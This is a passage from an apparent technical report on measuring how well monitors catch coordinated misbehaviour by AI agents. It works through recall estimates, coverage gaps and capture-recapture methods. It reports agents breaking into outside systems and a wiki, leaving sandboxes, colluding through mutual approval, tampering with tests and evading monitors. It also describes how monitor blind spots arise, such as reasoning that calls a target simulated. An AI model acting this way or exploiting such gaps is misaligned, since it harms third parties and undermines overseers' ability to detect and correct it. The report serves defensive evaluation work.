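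OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) questions how far companies can rely on such monitors, because Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, found that AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missed key details. His finding does not refute OpenAI's claim, because flagging one suspicious step is easier than reconstructing a whole attack. But an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received the June 27 alert let the run continue.

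### Few cases, and known for a reason

Two incidents are too few to estimate recall. Splitting them into smaller episodes, such as one for each team that formed on the Hugging Face board, adds little information because those teams shared tools, conventions and a log format, so they resemble variants of one template. With a within-template correlation of 0.5, any number of teams from one incident counts as at most two independent episodes. Two incidents then count as at most four, and a detector that caught all four would have a 95% interval for recall of about 51% to 100%.

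Known incidents are also unusual because somebody noticed them. Hugging Face detected an intruder in its own systems. The wiki had a public edit history, and a volunteer had been deleting the agents' pages since June 2. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, but both accounts can be true if the volunteer took the pages for spam and only the researchers recognised a group of AI agents working together.

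People found more cases as soon as they knew what to look for. Within five days of the wiki report, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). A day later, volunteers were still finding others (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). These cases probably don't remove the bias, because people searching the open web can find only groups that left public traces.

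The earlier made-up detector, which catches 90% of noisy episodes and 20% of quiet ones, shows how large the bias can be. With 50 episodes of each kind, its true recall is 55%. If people notice half of the noisy episodes but only 2% of the quiet ones, the known incidents will be 25 noisy and 1 quiet, and the detector's expected recall on those 26 is 87%. Including incidents that the operator learned of from the detector raises the figure further, because the detector is certain to have caught them.

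### Tuning after the incident

Developers improve their detectors after an incident, so replaying that incident later tests the detector on a case it was built to catch. OpenAI says it has improved the recall of its retrospective reviews for this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Murtuza's new word search has the same limitation. It matched 4,320 revisions partly because Murtuza chose the terms after reading a sample of them, so the result does not show how well the search would find messages in another incident.

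Evaluators could tune a detector on one incident and test it on the other, but both have been so widely publicized that developers almost certainly know about them. If the detector uses a language model as a judge, the model's training data may also include accounts of the incidents. Testing a version of the detector from before the first reports gives a fairer result, if the operator has kept one.

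When a detector has been tuned on an incident, a miss is more informative than a catch because it shows that something is clearly wrong. It therefore makes sense to replay both incidents after every major change. When the next incident comes to light, evaluators should run the version of the detector in use the day before and record the result before any developer changes the detector in response.

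## What a recall estimate can support

Catching 80 of 100 injected episodes supports some claims about a detector much better than others. The table lists six claims, from best supported to least supported. From the third claim down, each one also depends on the assumptions of the claim above it.

| Claim | In the running example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline works end to end | Reviewers escalated 45 episodes | Injected entries take the same route as real ones |
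| One detector version beats another | The new version catches 12 episodes that the old one missed, and misses 2 that it caught | Neither version gains more from artifacts, and both raise equally many false alarms |
| Recall on these templates | 80% | There are enough independent episodes, and the catch rule was fixed in advance |
| Recall on organic episodes of the same types | 95%, 67% and 30% for three types | Organic episodes are as easy to catch as injected ones |
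| Recall on all organic episodes | 54% | The mix of types is known, and no type is missing |
| Number of episodes missed | About 3 | Coverage is known, and every organic catch is real |

Even a crude synthetic episode full of artifacts can support the top claim. If its entries reach the classifier and the alarm reaches a reviewer, the connections between the stages worked that day.

### Why a comparison of versions can fail

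Comparing two versions of a detector on the same injected episodes can favour the worse version, because the two may respond differently to a flaw in the episodes. Suppose the old version catches 50 of 100 episodes from the agents' behaviour and another 30 because of an artifact. The new version does not respond to the artifact and catches 65 from behaviour. The operator keeps the old version because it caught 80 episodes against 65, even though the new one is better at detecting coordination from behaviour.

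Injecting harmless episodes would reveal the mistake. In this example, the artifact triggers the old version in 60% of all injected episodes, including harmless ones, and never triggers the new version. The correction described earlier then gives a recall estimate of 50% for the old version and 65% for the new one.

Mohsin and Rahman's general rule is that a detector's score can be credited to one cause, such as the decision to collude, only if the two groups it separates differ in nothing but that cause and what the agents write as a result. Injected attacks and background traffic nearly always differ in several ways, so two versions can get similar scores for different reasons.

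Versions of a monitor may also differ in how readily they raise an alarm. In April 2026, Anthropic ran two versions of one of its single-agent monitors on the same test sets. The newer version reasons in writing before giving a verdict.

| Test | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| METR attack strategies largely stopped | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Successful attacks in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
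| MonitorBench hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Real internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer version does better on most of these tests, but it also flags over three times as much real traffic, so some of its extra catches may come from flagging more of everything. A fairer test would adjust both versions to flag the same share of the same traffic. The METR tester had also worked mostly against the older version, which could favour the newer one. However, Anthropic notes that the attacks that got past only the older version were not developed against either.

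### From injected episodes to organic ones

The central assumption of injection is that the detector catches injected and organic episodes about equally often. A few real cases show how badly this assumption can fail.

In the April tests, Anthropic's newer monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. Anthropic later tried an even newer monitor on three real incidents in which a Claude model, working alone on a hacking exercise, had broken into outside systems. The monitor would probably have missed one of them. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident, because the model's written reasoning described the target as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

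The monitor would have caught a second incident, but probably only because the model noticed and described the harm it had done. Three incidents are too few to estimate recall (2 out of 3 has a 95% interval of about 21% to 94%), and this monitor mainly looks for sabotage. Still, its perfect score on synthetic cases clearly did not carry over to these incidents.

### Reweighting by type

Evaluators can weight recall on each type of episode by that type's share of organic episodes, which corrects for the difference in mix described in the opening section. Suppose the 100 injected episodes include credential theft, test tampering (agents falsify results so that faulty work passes) and mutual approval (agents approve each other's work without checking it). If the operator believes that half of all organic episodes are mutual approval, recall on that type gets half the weight.

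| Type | Injected | Caught | Recall | Share of organic episodes | Share × recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 60 | 57 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Test tampering | 30 | 20 | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| Mutual approval | 10 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100% | 54% |

The general formula is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where rᵢ is recall on type i and wᵢ is that type's share of organic episodes. Recall is 80% for the mix that the evaluators injected and 54% for the mix that the operator expects.

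The 54% estimate is also less precise than the 80% estimate. Its margin of error is about 15 percentage points even if all the episodes are independent, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 10 mutual-approval episodes. Evaluators who know the organic mix in advance should inject more of the types that are both common and hard to predict. Here, injecting 11 thefts, 34 cases of tampering and 55 of mutual approval would cut the margin to about 8 points without changing the total number of episodes.

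If the operator knows nothing about the mix of episode types, recall could be anywhere from 30% (all mutual approval) to 95% (all theft), ignoring random error. If mutual approval is known to make up between a quarter and a half of organic episodes, the range narrows to between 48% and 79%, whatever the split between the other two types.

The range doesn't cover types of episode that nobody thought to inject. If these make up 20% of organic episodes and the 54% applies to the rest, overall recall is between 43% (the detector misses all of the unknown types) and 63% (it catches them all). The operator can't check the 20% either. Anthropic's pre-release model tests had a gap of this kind. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its scope, which is what the models faced in the incidents. Anthropic has since added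 one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

Errors from the mix of episode types and from artifacts compound. In the earlier example, an artifact triggered alarms in 30% of injected episodes. If that rate is the same for all three types, the corrected recalls are 93%, 52% and 0%. Recall for mutual approval drops to 0% because the artifact alone could explain every catch of that type. With the organic mix, overall recall then falls to 34%.

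### Estimating how many episodes were missed

The operator usually wants to know how many organic episodes the detector missed. If the detector caught k organic episodes and its recall is R, the estimated total is k / R. Suppose reviewers confirmed 4 of the detector's catches as organic episodes during the 20 weeks. With a recall of 0.8, the total is about 5, so the detector missed about one. With a recall of 0.54, the total is about 7, so it missed about three.

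Four catches are compatible with a wide range of totals. If recall is exactly 0.8, the total could reasonably be anywhere from 4 to 8, and a total of 9 would produce 4 or fewer catches only about 2% of the time. If recall is 0.54, the range extends to about 14.

Dividing by type avoids having to guess the mix. If the 4 catches were two thefts, one case of tampering and one of mutual approval, the estimated total is

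2/0.95 + 1/0.67 + 1/0.30 ≈ 6.9

The detector misses most cases of mutual approval, so each one it catches counts as 3.3 episodes in the estimated total. One catch more or fewer would therefore change the total a lot. A type of episode with no catches adds nothing to the total, even though the detector may have missed several episodes of that type.

The calculation also requires confirmed cases. If one of the four turned out to be honest teamwork, the estimate would fall by 1.1 to 3.3 episodes, depending on that case's type.

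### When the detector catches nothing

A quiet period also carries information. If an operator had N organic episodes and the detector catches each one independently with probability q, the chance of no catches at all is

P(no catches) = (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.8, the detector would miss a single episode 20% of the time and both of two episodes 4% of the time. If it catches nothing, we can therefore reject two or more episodes at the 5% level, but one episode remains quite possible. The 4% is the chance of catching nothing if there were two episodes. The chance that there were two also depends on how common episodes are.

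Incomplete coverage reduces q. If the detector sees only half of the agents' activity and episodes are equally likely in both halves, q is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

| Recall | Coverage | Chance of catching an episode | Totals ruled out at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 2 or more |
| 54% | 100% | 0.54 | 4 or more |
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 6 or more |
| 54% | 50% | 0.27 | 10 or more |

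All of these limits assume that the detector misses each episode independently. Organic episodes from one operator often involve the same model on similar tasks, so a detector that misses one may well miss the others for the same reason. If results are correlated at 0.5, the value used earlier for variants of one template, the chance of missing both of two episodes at 80% recall is 12% instead of 4%. Under a standard model of correlated results (the beta-binomial), catching nothing at that recall with full coverage would rule out only seven or more episodes.

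The earlier argument by Anthropic that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once also relies on independence. Anthropic considers a model that decides independently at each opportunity, with the attack rate that maximizes the chance of exactly one attack. This model still has about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice, but 37 of those percentage points come from never attacking. If the model attacks at all, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%.

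Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate so exactly. That strengthens the argument if the real rate is higher, but if it is lower, a second attack is even less likely. A second attack also helps less if the monitor would miss it for the same reason it missed the first.

### Coverage

Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts show how a search can miss an incident by looking in the wrong place. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found the three incidents described above. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

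In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. Anthropic reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

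The July review would have missed the January incident even with perfect recall on the transcripts it examined, because the incident was not in them. The wider search largely closes that gap in coverage, but its own recall is still uncertain. It found all 4 known incidents, which is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from 51% to 100%. All four came from exercises built by one outside partner, so they are closer to variants of one template than to four independent tests.

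The share of agent activity that a detector receives can differ from the share of coordinated episodes it can catch. Suppose the detector receives the logs of a random half of the agents. For a four-agent episode, those logs include all four members only 6% of the time and at least two members 69% of the time. If the catch rule requires at least two members, the detector can't catch the other 31% of these episodes.

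Sampling single log entries can be worse. Anthropic's April update describes a monitor that checked 25% of actions with tool calls from the most common agent set-ups. The company notes that this still covers most of the material, because most transcripts contain many actions. That reasoning is weaker for a group in which each agent takes one important step. If a four-agent episode has one revealing entry per agent, a classifier that receives a random 25% of entries will receive at least two of the four only 26% of the time. An operator who samples should therefore sample whole groups, so that the detector receives either all of an episode or none of it.

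One way to measure coverage is to compare the detector's list of agent sessions with a source that doesn't depend on the logging system, such as bills for computing time. Agents that appear in the bills but not in the logs are outside coverage. A coverage estimate needs a date because coverage changes. ai.rud.is notes that in August Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

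Multiplying recall by coverage also assumes that episodes are no more common outside the monitored area than inside it. Anthropic treats its coverage gaps roughly this way, as a fixed reduction in recall. It considers the model unlikely to exploit them, partly because the model did not mention them when asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses. If agents knew about the gaps and kept 90% of their episodes in the unmonitored half, the chance of catching an episode would fall from 0.4 to 0.08. A period with no catches would then rule out only totals of 36 or more episodes.

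### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Injection is not the only way to estimate missed episodes. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two detectors can replace the two catches. If detector A finds n_A organic episodes, detector B finds n_B, and m episodes appear on both lists, the estimated total is

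N = n_A × n_B / m

This uses the same overlap as the two-detector estimate of recall in the opening section. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the method for two inspectors who check the same products for defects. The method requires only each inspector's total and the number of defects both found.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies a version of the formula that corrects for small samples:

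N = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword search flagged 49 and a classifier based on meaning flagged 56, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 57 / 31 − 1, or about 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The two methods found 75 markets between them, which leaves an estimated 16 that neither found. If these were agent episodes and every flag were correct, the keyword search would have an estimated recall of 49/91, or 54%.

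*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza war, lists four assumptions behind the method. For agent episodes they become:

1. Both detectors search the same set of episodes.
2. Each detector is equally likely to catch every episode.
3. A catch by one detector does not make a catch by the other more or less likely.
4. Evaluators can tell when two alarms concern the same episode.

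Failing to match alarms for the same case makes the estimated total too high. If evaluators missed 5 of the 30 shared cases, the total in the example would rise from 91 to about 109. This could happen if a group of agents pauses for a week and one detector flags only the activity before the pause while the other flags only the activity after it.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and are probably the bigger problem. Suppose the earlier detector, which catches 90% of noisy episodes and 20% of quiet ones, is paired with a second detector that has the same catch rates. With 50 episodes of each kind, each detector catches 55. If they work independently within each kind, about 42.5 episodes appear on both lists, so the estimated total is 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71, instead of the true 100. By this estimate, about 4 episodes were missed by both detectors, when the real number is about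 32.

The lists in this example overlap too much because both contain mostly noisy episodes, not because one detector influenced the other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists can become dependent in this way when some cases are easier to catch than others. One list can also affect the other directly. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives the example of people who test positive for hepatitis A and are then more likely to go to hospital, which puts them on both the laboratory's and the hospital's list. The same problem arises if an alarm from A prompts an operator's staff to run B on the same group. Evaluators usually can't distinguish these two kinds of dependence using only the two lists.

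Evaluators can sometimes reduce the bias by estimating noisy and quiet episodes separately. In the example, this correctly gives 50 of each, but the quiet estimate would be very unstable in practice because only 2 quiet episodes appear on both lists. If both detectors miss every quiet episode, the quiet group is empty.

The bias also disappears if the two detectors are independent and one of them is equally likely to find every episode. A random audit would therefore pair well with A, because it selects quiet and noisy groups equally often, provided that reviewers recognise both. But audits find very few rare events, so a detector that uses a different source of information, such as network traffic or staff reports, is more practical. If that detector tends to find the episodes A misses and miss the ones A finds, the two lists will overlap too little and the estimated number of episodes will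 be too high.

Injected episodes can reveal the dependence between detectors because evaluators know the real total. Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 injected episodes, detector B catches 60, and 56 are caught by both. If the detectors were independent, both would catch about 48 of the same episodes. Capture-recapture would estimate 80 × 60 / 56, or about 86 episodes instead of 100, so it undercounts by 14% on these templates. The undercount on organic episodes could be larger if the templates include few quiet episodes.

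### Agents and attackers that adapt

A recall estimate applies to agents that don't change their behaviour in response to the detector. As described earlier, Mohsin and Rahman's monitor caught fewer colluders after the colluders learned of it. Mohsin and Rahman also cite Das and colleagues (2026), who warned colluders that a probe was monitoring them. At a fixed threshold, the probe then caught fewer of them, but its AUROC barely changed, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would not have noticed the drop in recall.

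Anthropic acknowledges that its protections rely significantly on attackers not knowing how they work, and would be somewhat less effective against a competent person who did. They might, for example, plant instructions in a model's training data. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic left details of the most important weaknesses out of the public version of its update so that future models would not learn them from search results or training data.

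An operator could handle its own results the same way. The finding that the classifier catches only 30% of mutual-approval episodes is useful to both the operator and an attacker. The operator can publish the lowest recall for any episode type without naming the type, and give auditors the full breakdown.

Agents may also adapt to the detector during training without anyone planning it. If an operator penalises agents whenever the detector raises an alarm, they may learn to avoid the alarm instead of the behaviour. Mohsin and Rahman cite research in which agents began to collude while training against an overseer. Anthropic says it modified a new classifier for its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Evaluators should treat the old recall figure as invalid after any training that involved the detector.

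### How quickly an estimate ages

A recall estimate can become outdated the day after the test if the operator changes something that affects recall. If the change is to the classifier, its threshold or a later filter, evaluators can quickly rescore the stored injected episodes. The results become less informative as developers learn from the missed episodes, so each round also needs some new templates.

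When the agents' model changes, evaluators have to run the templates again with the new model, because the stored episodes show how the old one wrote and acted. In Anthropic's test, the same monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack and about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's in another incident. The incidents differed in other ways, but removing Mythos 5's reasoning raised the share of its actions flagged to a similar level, so much of the gap seems to come from how the model reasoned.

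A new model can also change the mix of organic episodes. In Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In separate tests, attempts to leave the sandbox fell from about 60% to almost none. Anthropic cautions that an automated tester was actively provoking the models, so the figures don't measure how common either behaviour is in normal use. But if an operator switched models and one type of misbehaviour fell by half while another nearly vanished, overall recall would change even if recall on each type stayed the same.

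A small batch of new episodes can show whether the old estimate has become badly wrong. Suppose evaluators inject 30 episodes, each from a different template, after a change. If recall is still 80%, the detector will catch 19 or fewer only about 3% of the time. If recall has fallen to 60%, it will catch 19 or fewer about 71% of the time. A result of 19 or fewer is a good reason to repeat the full test, but a better result doesn't rule out a smaller drop.

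### A model reporting statement

The four figures that GovAI asks companies to publish concern single-agent monitoring. For coordinated episodes, readers also need the templates, the catch rule and the artifact result to work out which of the six claims the evidence supports. With the invented figures from the running example, an operator could publish this:

> From 4 May to 20 September 2026, we injected 100 coordinated episodes into our agent logs, five a week among about 10,000 groups. They came from 20 templates with five variants each and covered credential theft, test tampering and mutual approval. We counted an episode as caught if version 4.2 of our classifier raised an alarm within a week of the last step, naming at least two members and at most three other agents. The classifier caught 80 of the 100 episodes (95% interval 64% to 90%, allowing for similarity between variants), with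 recall on individual types ranging from 30% to 95%. It also raised alarms on about 0.2% of harmless groups. Human reviewers escalated 45 of the 100 episodes. The classifier flagged 30 of 100 harmless injected episodes but almost no comparable real work, so artifacts of injection probably raised measured recall. Corrected recall is about 71% if artifacts and evidence of an attack trigger alarms independently, and between 50% and 80% otherwise, ignoring random error. The classifier received logs from about half of all agent activity. We do not know the mix of organic episodes, so we do not estimate recall for them. These results apply to the classifier and agent models in use on 20 September 2026, and we will repeat the test when either changes.
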